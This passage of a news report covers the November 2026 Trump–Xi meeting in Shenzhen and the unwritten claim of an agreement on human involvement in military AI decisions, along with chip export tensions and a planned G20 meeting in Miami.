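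Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it appeared in the official accounts. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

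The new chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round of the AI dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).
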